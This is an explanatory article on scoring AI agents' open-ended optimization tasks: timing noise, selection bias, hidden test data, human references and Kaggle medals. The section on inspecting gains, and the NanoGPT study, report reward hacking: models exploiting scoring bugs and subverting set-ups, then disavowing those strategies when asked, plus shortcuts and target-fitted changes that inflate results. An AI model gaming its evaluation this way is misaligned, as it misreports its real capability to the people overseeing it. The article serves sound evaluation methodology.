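# How to score optimization tasks when the best possible result is unknown

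## What it means to score a task with no known best result

The goal of an optimization task is to move a number in a given direction, such as by reducing a program's running time, the length of a delivery route, or a model's prediction error. The task is open-ended when nobody knows the best achievable value. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code editor to work through a job in many steps, now spend hours on such tasks. Comparing two agents requires turning their results into scores.

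Scoring is easy when a task has a right answer. An agent's answer to a sum is correct or it isn't, a repaired program passes its tests or fails them, and full marks means everything is correct. When the task is to speed up a program, the best possible time is unknown, so there is no obvious result to award full marks. If an agent cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 50, a grader can confirm the 50 with a clock, but can't tell from it whether the agent found nearly all the possible savings or missed a change that would have cut the time to 12.

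*ALE-Bench*, by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, collects 40 open-ended problems from the contests of AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In one problem, the contestant's program must pick a set number of delivery orders from a large collection and plan the shortest tour it can that reaches every pickup before its drop-off. Human contestants refine their programs for weeks, but nobody can compute the best possible tour, because finding a provably best answer becomes infeasible as such problems get larger.

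*InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) for innovation, lists other ways a best result can be missing: the optimum may be unknown, it may be intractable, or it may not exist, as when results can keep approaching a limit without ever reaching it. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, describes code for graphics chips as something engineers can always make faster. That can't be literally true, because a chip moves only so many bytes per second. It is safer to say that nobody knows where the improvement stops.

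These tasks can still use a right-or-wrong check to decide which attempts count. Each task in *Frontier-Eng* has read-only material for the agent, a working solution to start from, and a fixed evaluator. For every attempt, the evaluator returns whether the hard constraints were met and a score, which is meaningful only if they were. In a battery task, for instance, the agent starts with a constant charging current and looks for a faster schedule, and the evaluator rejects any schedule that breaks the safety limits on voltage or temperature. The agent has a fixed number of attempts, including invalid ones, and its result is its best valid score.

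### The vocabulary, on one program

Suppose a company runs a nightly program that takes 100 seconds to total its sales. An agent must make the program faster without changing its output. The *objective* is the number the agent has to raise or lower, here the running time in seconds. The *starting solution* is the working program the agent receives, and most scoring methods give it a score of zero. The *budget* is the limit on time, money, computing power or the number of tests.

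METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. METR, which measures what AI models can do, gave people eight hours of active work and the help of an AI model to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). The eight hours are part of the result, because a different time limit can produce a different winner. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 26 engineering tasks, with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to the full allowance, which was 4 to 18 hours depending on the task. Every model scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full limit.

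A *reference* is a result that other results are compared against, usually one that a human expert reached under a stated budget. Suppose an experienced engineer brought the sales program down to 50 seconds in eight hours. The same engineer might have reached 40 with another week, so the reference is not necessarily the best possible result. The *best known result* is the best valid result anyone has reached so far. It may begin as the engineer's 50, but if an agent later gets to 20 seconds, the best known result becomes 20 while the reference stays at 50.

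A *bound* is a proved or physical limit that no valid result can pass. If the program must read a file that the disk needs 10 seconds to deliver, then 10 seconds is a bound, and a measured time of 8 seconds is evidence of a measurement error or cheating. The bound may be unreachable. The best possible time for this program might be 14 seconds without anyone knowing it. *Headroom* is the distance between a result and the bound or, if there is no useful bound, between the result and an estimate of the best possible one. The engineer's program has 40 seconds of headroom, but it can improve by only 36 seconds if the best possible time is 14.

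Published benchmarks often merge several of these ideas into a single "full mark", and a reader has to find out which one lies behind it. *FrontierCS* (2025) gives full marks to a solution that passes a threshold, which comes from a human expert's solution on some problems and from a bound on others. Cole and colleagues call their full mark the ceiling and are open about how mixed its origins are:

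- On six tasks the ceiling is an exact answer, such as every chess puzzle solved.
- Six more rest on estimated engineering bounds, and an agent earns the full score there once it has covered 95% of the distance.
- Four lie a set margin beyond the best known result. One of these is a building design whose concrete must cost 0.37% less than in the best design known.
- Eight come from a model or a reference solution of what is attainable.
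- The task authors simply chose the last two as targets.

A score of 60% therefore means something different from task to task, even within one benchmark. Some ceilings may be unreachable, and agents may exceed others. So Cole and colleagues warn that their scores only roughly compare the remaining room for improvement, and they caution against reading them as percentages of human capability.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

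Which arithmetic is meaningful for a score depends on its type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero point is a convention. Going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, yet 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. A ratio scale, such as length, money or time, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning.

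The scale types also differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows a change of unit and of zero point (y = mx + c, with m positive), and a ratio scale allows only a change of unit (y = mx).

Unlike running time in seconds, contest points usually aren't a ratio scale, because whoever wrote the rules decided where zero lies. On a leaderboard that Imajuku and colleagues show, first place has 2,691,447,336 points and second place has 2,661,813,425, a lead of 1.1%. If the organizers had subtracted 2.6 billion from every total, the same two programs would have about 91 million and 62 million points, and the lead would be nearly 50%.

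The same difficulty can occur even when the units seem reliable, as money does. One delivery plan might cost $20,000 in fuel and another $10,000, half as much. Including the $980,000 warehouse rent, which no plan can change, brings the totals to $1,000,000 and $990,000, a difference of 1%. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in planning and scheduling algorithms, scores each solution by its ratio to a reference. It notes that where most of the objective is a fixed cost, all teams score close to 1, and the problem affects the ranking less than its nominal weight implies. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022), an account of a competition in running power grids, treats this as a general issue, since every objective implicitly contains some constant that distorts relative comparisons but has no bearing on the quality of a solution.

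Even on a scale with a true zero, such as running time, a grader can correctly measure improvement as a difference or as a ratio. If a program's running time falls from 80 seconds to 40 and then to 20, the program saves 40 seconds and then 20, but its speed doubles each time. A grader who scores seconds saved will give the second step half as much credit as the first, while one who scores speedup will give them equal credit.

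### From the result to the ability

People mostly want to use a score to judge the agent, which takes more inference than judging the program. In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argued that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement.

The argument depends on two inferences. The first is from the measurement to what it measures, for instance from marks on a maths test to skill at answering maths questions. The second is from that skill to what people care about, which is being good at maths. Both inferences preserve order fairly well, so whoever scores higher is probably better. They preserve the relative size of differences only if the quantities at each step are extremely closely related. Somebody with 6 out of 10 has 50% more marks than somebody with 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50%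 better at maths.

Sometimes a measurement closely matches the quality it is meant to capture. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures almost exactly what "fast" means. In football, running speed, height and strength all have proper units, but they correlate only loosely with being a good player, and no one can say what a player twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would look like.

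Lewis then applies the test to METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if a model can complete it half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one version change would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. One could reply that time is the right measure and that our intuitions about ability compress it, much as hearing compresses loudness. Lewis takes this reply seriously but notes that it implies a doctoral student is many orders of magnitude better at maths than a five-year-old.

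Composite measures do little better on this account. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Its zero and unit are conventions, so GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current one. The distances between scores depend on the curve Epoch assumes between capability and benchmark score, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. The larger worry is that people keep designing new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, so the measure changes along with the models.

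In an optimization task like this one, the clock directly measures what the company wants to reduce, which is running time. A result can therefore show that one program is twice as fast as another, but it doesn't follow that the agent that wrote it is twice as able, because gains get harder to find. In *Frontier-Eng*'s runs, the frequency of improvements fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts already made, and their size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of improvements already found. The first halving of a running time may take one obvious repair, while removing the last few seconds above the bound may take a new algorithm. If one agent stops at 50 seconds and another gets to 25, the second may have had just one more idea, or it may be far more able.

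The practical value of an improvement can also differ from its size on the scale. If the sales program must finish within 30 seconds, cutting its runtime from 50 seconds to 25 provides all the value, and a further cut to 20 adds none. Lewis advises arguing about specific matters in their own units where possible, and considers money the least bad general measure. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the same theme, recommends checking the units before taking any score seriously.

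### Four families of method and three tests

Graders can score such a task in four broad ways. Normalizing against people rescales results so that the starting solution scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. Measuring headroom gives the share of the distance to the bound, or to an estimated best, that an agent has closed. With moving baselines, the grader updates the baseline whenever an agent beats the record and credits the agent for the improvement. Ranking uses only the order of the results and ignores the size of the differences.

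The choice matters more as agents improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that bear on AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A yardstick that sat safely above every agent two years ago may now sit below several of them. Three tests bring out how each method copes:

1. Does it still separate agents that have all passed the reference? A score that no longer does so for agents of different ability has reached *saturation*.
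2. Do old scores stay comparable with new ones, or does a change of yardstick quietly alter what last year's 0.8 meant?
3. Does the number mean something outside the benchmark, in seconds, dollars or hours of human work?

All the methods use the same invented example, which has two tasks and three agents. Task A is the sales program, and Task B is a programming contest.

| | Task A: running time in seconds (lower is better) | Task B: contest points (higher is better) |
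|---|---|---|
| Starting solution | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expert (the reference) | 50 | 1,500 |
| Bound | 10 | 1,700 |
| Agent X | 50 | 1,575 |
| Agent Y | 25 | 1,500 |
| Agent Z | 20 | 1,450 |

Agent X ties with the expert on the program and beats the expert in the contest. Agent Y beats the expert on the program and ties in the contest. Agent Z has the fastest program but is the only agent to do worse than the expert in the contest. The best known results are Z's 20 seconds and X's 1,575 points, and both leave some room for improvement. Only the seconds have a true zero. The agents rank Z, Y, X on Task A and in the opposite order on Task B, so the data alone don't determine who did best overall, and the overall ranking will change with the scoring method.

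## Checking that a measured gain is real

The table of agents X, Y and Z is based on the assumption that every number can be trusted, so agent Z gets full credit for its 20-second program. A grader can't assume this about a real result. The timing may have been lucky, the program may be fast only on the data the agent practised with, or it may skip part of the work. No scoring method can repair such an error later, so the grader checks the result before scoring it. The grader fixes the rules and the budget, repeats noisy measurements, measures again after the agent has finished, tests on hidden data, and inspects how the agent obtained the gain, in that order.

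### Fixing the rules and the budget

Before the agent starts, the grader should write down what counts as correct output, which files the agent may change, which machine does the timing and how much the agent may spend. For the sales program, this includes whether the agent may store yesterday's totals and add only today's sales. That could be the best idea anyone has, or it could give wrong totals whenever the company corrects an old record, so a grader who decided after seeing the results would be choosing the winner.

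The same goes for the time limit, which can decide the winner, as it did in Cole and colleagues' tests. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 open-ended machine learning research tasks. The lead changed there too, passing from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.1 after about three hours.

Written rules also need enforcing. In July 2026 METR published a study of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. Agents tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR let them edit only one file and used protected programs to time the run and compute the error from the model's raw predictions. METR also checked that the model was untrained when timing started.

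### Repeating noisy measurements

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice on the same machine, because competition from other processes and the contents of the processor's cache vary. The usual remedy is to run the old and new programs many times and test whether the difference in running time is larger than chance would explain.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retimed the solutions in four benchmarks of short Python functions. Each of the 1,538 tasks comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Two of the benchmarks had originally timed each program once, and the other two five or six times. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times and found the second one significantly faster on only 94 tasks, or 6.11%. Some of those results may also be due to chance, since a test at the 5% level can find a difference in up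 to one in twenty pairs that have none.

They then read 308 of the pairs that had shown no significant difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement; one had only reordered some conditions. The other 209 contained a plausible improvement that the test inputs were too easy to reveal. An algorithm whose work grows with the square of the input size should beat one whose work grows with the cube, but on a list of four items both finish in microseconds. Repeating such a test more times is no substitute for using a larger input. When Le and colleagues tried harder tests, written by language models, on 1,345 pairs, about a quarter showed a significant gain.

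Larger programs offer larger gains, though not reliably. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits three benchmarks built from real software projects. Each task has a workload to time and a reference patch, a change meant to make the code faster. Chen and colleagues replayed all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips. For each replay, they checked whether the patch still made the code faster and whether the gain still met the benchmark's original rule for accepting the task.

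| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least, because its typical gain was so close to zero that a small fluctuation could erase it. GSO's result is less bad than it looks, because a task had to pass 12 times in a row, and its rule generally requires every selected test to stay at least 1.2 times as fast as before. If the replays were independent, a task with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

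Chen and colleagues also found that a ranking can change even when the measurements stay the same. Eight submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. This is partly because SWE-fficiency's averaging formula gives a submission's ten worst tasks, out of 498, between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Limiting the penalty for any one task changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. Keeping only the reliable tasks raises another problem. In the audit, 450 tasks from these two benchmarks passed every replay, and on 384 of them at least one of ten public submissions had already matched or beaten the reference.

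The grader should time the old and new programs on the same machine, because machines differ in speed. METR gives an example from the speedrun. The record was 86.10 seconds, but a contributor who re-ran the record program got 86.74, and then 86.22 with a new improvement. Compared with the published record, the improved program looks slower. The contest instead credits the difference between the contributor's two timings, so it subtracted 0.52 seconds from the old record, for a new official record of 85.58.

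Repeated runs must also match the conditions of use. The sales program runs once a night and has to read its file from disk. If a grader runs it 40 times in a row, the operating system may keep the file in memory after the first run, and the other 39 timings will then leave out the time needed to read it from disk.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) accounts for timing noise in the score. The benchmark has 722 routines, mostly from scientific computing and machine learning. For each test input, it divides the old program's median time by the new one's. It counts the result only if, according to a statistical test, equally fast programs would show a difference this clear less than 10% of the time. Otherwise it records a speedup of 1, meaning no change.

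Budanaz and colleagues also measured how much an agent's results vary between attempts, by giving the same model the same task 20 times. On one task, the programs that Qwen3.8-27B wrote ranged from about half the original speed to 100 times the original speed. Timing each program more carefully would not reduce this variation. They calculate that the smallest speed difference a comparison can detect on 40 routines, with one attempt at each, is roughly 1.3 to 2 times.

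### Why the best of many results looks too good

Suppose an agent writes 650 versions of the sales program that all have a true running time of 50 seconds. Each timing contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Each timing is right on average, but the agent reports the lowest of the 650, which is on average about 3.1 standard deviations below the true time. So it will report about 43.8 seconds, a 12% gain that doesn't exist. This is called *selection bias*, and it occurs because the agent reports the same lucky measurement that led it to choose the version.

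A timing more than 3 standard deviations too low occurs about once in 740 tries, so 650 tries will more likely than not include at least one. The bias from picking the fastest timing grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 versions to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Averaging several timings of every version reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With *k* timings each, the noise in the average shrinks to 2/√*k* seconds. With eight timings, the noise is 0.7 seconds, and the best of the 650 averages still looks about 2.2 seconds too fast.

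Fresh runs remove the false gain of 6.2 seconds. The grader takes the winning version, discards the timings that made it win, and runs it another 40 times. The noise in these runs didn't affect the choice, so the new average is unbiased, with a standard error of 2/√40, or about 0.3 seconds. Mixing the old timings with the new ones would bring back some of the false gain. So would re-running 20 finalists and reporting the best new average. If all 20 were equally good, that average would be about 0.6 seconds too low.

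Usually some versions really are faster than others, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. If the true running times also follow a normal distribution, the real share of the winner's apparent lead is on average τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true times and σ is that of the noise. If both are 2 seconds, the winner looks about 8.8 seconds faster than the average version but is really about 4.4 seconds faster. When an agent only adjusts settings, the true differences may be tiny compared with the noise, in which case nearly all of the lead is luck.

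A lucky timing can also mislead the agent while it works. If a lucky run sets its record at 43.8 seconds, a version that truly takes 47 looks slower, and the agent may throw away a real improvement.

### Re-running the winners in the NanoGPT study

The figure of 650 comes from METR's study, in which GPT-5.5 produced about that many versions of the training program, largely by recombining a few settings. METR ran six models, each starting from the speedrun's 78th record, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The models could score their versions as often as they liked, and METR told them to explore with few runs and confirm promising versions with eight.

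After the agents finished, METR re-ran, more than 40 times each, every version that had seemed to make progress and the top three for every $500 spent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded better scores while working, but in the re-runs their final programs were no faster than the starting program, so their apparent progress was noise. The re-runs confirmed gains of about 1.5% (roughly 1.3 seconds) for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% (roughly 0.9 seconds) for GPT-5.5.

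Those two models had also looked better during their runs. METR lists each model's main changes with the gain each change seemed to bring at the time, and those gains add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and a little over 1.6% for GPT-5.5. Selection bias would produce this kind of shortfall, though the gains from separate changes don't always add up exactly.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes were fit to merge into the shared program. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves usable gains of around 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

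The larger rejected changes were brittle. In the speedrun, training has to bring the model's prediction error down to 3.28. One change by Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end until the error reached that value. Another, by GPT-5.5, stopped updating part of the model once the error came within about 0.001 of it. Each seemed to save around half a percent, but the saving depended on a close fit to this exact target. Forty re-runs can't expose this weakness because they all use the same target, so someone who knew what the program was for had to find it.

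METR regards these changes as a special case of cheating, but the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were quite reasonable. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, which produced a gain of about 0.4%. The model found it by studying how long each training step took. Most of the agents' other work was "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for training other models.

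### Testing on data the agent has never seen

Re-running a program doesn't remove luck that comes from the choice of test data. Suppose an agent builds image classifiers and scores them on 1,000 fixed pictures. A classifier that gets 80% right in general might get 82% right on these, and it will get 82% every time. Across different sets of 1,000 pictures, its score would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If 650 equally good classifiers made independent errors, the best of them would score almost 84%. In practice the overestimate is smaller, because classifiers tested on the same pictures often get the same ones wrong.

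The remedy is to give the agent feedback from validation data and keep separate test data for the final result. In AutoResearchExam, agents may submit as many solutions as they like. After each submission they see a validation score and the time left, but never a test score. Whenever a submission sets a new best validation score, the benchmark also scores it on the hidden test data. The main result is the test score of the submission with the best validation score so far, averaged over the 24 hours, so an early improvement counts for longer than a late one.

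The hidden score can fall during a run even though the best validation score can only rise. This happened while Fable 5.1 was speeding up a language model's text generation on ordinary processors. One choice looked like progress to the agent but made the solution worse on the hidden test.

Bespoke Labs calculates the gap between a model's average validation result *V* and average test result *T* as (*V* − *T*)/max(|*V*|, |*T*|). With *V* at 0.60 and *T* at 0.54, the gap is 10%. Bespoke Labs warns that a gap alone doesn't prove that the agent has overfitted, or fitted its solution to peculiarities of the validation data. The test data may be harder. A gap that widened as the agent sent in more submissions would be stronger evidence of overfitting.

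Models that submitted more often did not do better on the hidden tests (the correlation was weakly negative, at −0.26). A language model classified 200 sampled rounds per model and judged that 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds only adjusted the settings of an existing method, against 7% of Fable 5.1's. Such tuning rounds produce many nearly equal versions, and selection bias does the most harm when versions are nearly equal. Fable 5.1 may have done some tuning that the submitted rounds don't show, because it sometimes compared several versions itself before submitting one.

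When the submission is a program, the hidden data are new inputs. Budanaz and colleagues generate one secret set of inputs for the agent's feedback and another for the final grade, and they recommend unlimited feedback but only one final submission. When they relaxed this protection and used fixed inputs, one program scored a speedup of 5,309 times. On new inputs it was 20 times faster than the original, so the score combined a large real gain with a false one.

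If a grader reports the test score after every attempt and the agent's developers make changes in response, the hidden test data becomes validation data and is no longer useful for checking whether a gain is real.

### Inspecting how the agent obtained the gain

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, METR described increasingly clear examples on its own tasks. Models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. When METR asked about such strategies, the same models disavowed them and correctly identified them as something users didn't want.

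An impossible score is easy to recognize as false. An unexpectedly good but possible score is harder to judge on an open-ended task, because the grader has no known answer to compare it with. Such results are also the goal of the task, and a program that runs five times faster might contain a new idea or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Choosing the best of many attempts makes the problem worse, for the same reason as with noise. If one attempt in a hundred exploits a flaw, and doing so raises the score more than legitimate improvements do, that attempt will be chosen.

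Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same problem a year after METR's report. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, they tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 tasks that involved speeding up programs. A few of the first results were far larger than any speedup they could later verify, and they traced some of these to shortcuts. Hidden correctness tests were not enough to catch the shortcuts, because a program can produce correct output and still be fast because of a peculiarity of the test. They therefore screened for suspicious results automatically, then examined the agents' logs and code by hand. They discarded the results that came from shortcuts and repeated those tasks under stricter rules.

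They also concede that the boundary is unclear. Tuning a program to one fixed workload can be good engineering if the program will only ever handle that workload. A sales program that assumes every price is in dollars is fine for a company that sells only in dollars, but would be a shortcut in a benchmark meant to reward general methods. Their test is to replace the data with equivalent data and see whether the gain remains. What counts as equivalent depends on the program's purpose, so the rules should define it before the agent starts.

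A gain can also be real and permitted without being the agent's own discovery. In preliminary runs, METR started agents from a much older speedrun record and found that some models knew about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. METR left these runs out of its main evidence and moved the starting point to the 78th record. When METR questioned the models, none showed knowledge of anything after that record.

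A proved bound, if the grader has one, is more conclusive than any of these checks, because a result that beats it must come from an error or cheating. If the sales program seems to beat its 10-second bound, the file may already have been in memory, the clock may be wrong, or the program may not be reading the whole file. Budanaz and colleagues use hardware limits in this way, alongside automatic checks of the code. These flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, about half a percent, for manual inspection.

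Staying within the bound doesn't prove that a result is valid. Agent Z's time of 20 seconds is well above the bound, but a program that skipped a third of the sales would also have a time well above it. Suppose a grader has timed Z's program again on a fresh file, compared its totals and read its code, and that Z's result and the other five in the table have passed.

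## Scoring against human experts

The six results in the table are now trustworthy, but a grader can't add seconds to contest points. A common remedy is to measure each result in units of what a human expert achieved on the same task:

normalized score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

On Task A, the engineer saved 50 seconds and Agent Y saved 75, so Agent Y's score is (25 − 100) / (50 − 100) = 1.50. Both differences are negative and their signs cancel, so the formula works whether the goal is to lower a number or raise it. On Task B, the expert gained 500 points and Agent Z gained 450, so Agent Z's score is 0.90.

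| | Task A | Task B | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.075 |
| Agent Y | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Agent Z | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.25 |

An agent that makes the program slower scores below 0. Scores can also exceed 1, though some graders cap them at 1 or take logarithms.

The formula solves one problem with scales. Subtracting cancels the $980,000 warehouse rent, which is in the result, the start and the reference, and dividing removes the unit. But the grader still has to choose between differences and ratios. Suppose the company instead records how many times the program could run in an hour, which is 36 at the start, 72 for the engineer, 144 for Y and 180 for Z. Y now scores 3.00 on this task and Z scores 4.00, so Z has the higher average, 2.45 to 2.00. The two ways of measuring speed always give the same score only at 0, the starting speed, and 1, the engineer's speed.

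The tie between Y and Z also depends on the engineer having stopped at exactly 50 seconds. If the engineer had reached 40, Y would lead with an average of 1.125 to Z's 1.117. If the engineer had stopped at 60, Z would lead with 1.45 to 1.44. With a stronger reference on Task A, each second saved there adds less to the score, which lowers Z's average more than Y's because Z's strength is Task A. So the human result affects how the agents rank against each other as well as how they compare with people.

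### Which human, and under what conditions

Suppose the company gives the sales program to five engineers instead of one, with eight hours each. Four cut its running time to 40, 50, 60 and 80 seconds. The fifth delivers a program that gives wrong totals. The grader could turn these attempts into a reference in several ways.

| How the grader sets the reference | Reference (seconds) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
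| Best of the five | 40 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Median of the four valid programs | 55 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Median of all five, counting the failure as 100 seconds | 60 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Mean of all five, counting the failure as 100 seconds | 66 | 1.47 | 2.21 | 2.35 |

Agent X is 17% short of human performance in the first row and 47% beyond it in the last, with the same program.

Leaving out failed attempts makes people look better than they were and lowers every agent's score. METR's time horizons have a similar problem, because METR takes the human time for a task from successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling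 time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more reliable than the comparison with people at any one date.

Even the type of average matters when people differ this much. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that it averages the times of several successful human attempts using the geometric mean, and that the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

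The grader should handle failures by agents and people the same way. If an agent's broken program counts as no improvement while a person's is dropped from the data, the comparison favours people.

The best of several engineers' results is harder to beat than a typical result, and it gets harder as more engineers try. If their results follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2. The best human result is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how many people tried. The agent's number of attempts matters too, since comparing the best of its eight runs with one person's only try favors the agent.

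The score also depends on who the experts are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, estimates the time needed by people who know the field but have no context for the particular task. For the sales program, that would be a good engineer who has never seen it. A colleague who has maintained it for years might reach 50 seconds in an afternoon. The agent starts in much the same position as the newcomer, but it would replace or help the colleague.

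Time limits need the same care. METR's study of the fine-tuning script allowed eight hours of active work. That is more working time than eight hours on the clock, which would include time spent waiting for the script to finish.

The strength of a human reference depends on the tools people use. In the same study, METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group reached in eight. Both groups fit the description "skilled people with eight hours and an AI assistant", yet the Fable 5 group would supply the stronger reference. Banning AI help makes the reference easier to reproduce, but the reference then reflects a way of working that many engineers have abandoned. If the grader allows AI help, a score of 1 means that the agent alone matched a person working with a particular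 model, so the grader has to name the model.

People may also try less hard than they could, especially on long tasks for modest pay. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong forum post, compares Claude Opus 4.5's reliability with that of METR's human participants to find the task length at which the two are equal. The result was 444 billion minutes, but it falls to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. A figure that changes this much is useless as a measurement, and the post concludes that METR needs better human baselines. The estimated date at which models reach human level changed much less, from early to late 2026.

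### Medals as a reference from a crowd

Hiring experts is expensive, so some graders use contests that experts have already entered. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 finished competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. For each competition, the agent gets the description, the data, one graphics processor and 24 hours. The benchmark finds where the agent's result would have placed on the final leaderboard and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if that place earns one under Kaggle's rules. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

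The rules depend on the number of teams:

| | Under 100 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams | top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

Kaggle wants a medal to reflect a similar achievement in every competition, but its medal cutoffs change in coarse steps with the number of teams. The lowest place that wins bronze is 96th with 240 teams and 100th with 999, so the agent has to beat 60% of the field in the smaller competition and 90% in the larger one.

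A medal also hides how far the agent was from the next threshold. *MLZero* (2025), which describes a system for automating machine learning, lists the thresholds for some of the competitions:

| Competition | Median team | Bronze | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting toxic comments (higher is better) | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9874 |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed (higher is better) | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.9791 |
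| Finding cacti in aerial photographs (higher is better) | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Classifying leaves (lower is better) | 0.1083 | 0.0153 | 0.0000 |

The gap between the bronze and gold thresholds is 0.001 in the toxic comments competition and 0.287 in the pizza requests competition. In the cactus competition, a score of 0.9999 wins no medal, while 1.0000, the maximum, wins gold. Thresholds this close together may help explain why OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the first tests in 2024, won gold in 9.4% of its attempts but silver in only 4.1% and bronze in only 3.4%.

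The Kaggle contestants and MLE-bench's agents worked under different conditions. Kaggle teams often have weeks or months, and many competitions allow up to five scored submissions a day. The agents could only check that a submission was valid. But many of the competitions are old, and Chan and colleagues note that the agents often had more recent technology than the original contestants. Where Kaggle had never released the original test set, Chan and colleagues built a new one, usually by setting aside a tenth of the training data. In those competitions, the agents' scores and the human scores come from similar but different data.

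The first medal rates were low. With one attempt per competition, o1-preview's rate was 16.9%, which rose to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. GPT-4o's rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when its time limit was raised from 24 hours to 100. A medal in every competition would be a very high standard for one person, since as of 2024 only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

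Rates reported in 2026 can be far higher, but they don't all cover the same set of competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions (85.71%). Its developers picked the seven from the 22 simplest competitions, using earlier agents' medal rates to get a mix of difficulty, and ran their agent once on each. One more or one fewer medal would change the rate by 14 percentage points. *Praxist* (2026) uses all 75 competitions and counts a missing result as no medal. Its developers declined to compare their results with the public MLE-bench leaderboard, where other teams had run their agents under different conventions.

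Once an agent wins gold, medals can't measure further improvement. Its raw results might still show progress, except in competitions like the cactus one.

### The games tester and the record holder

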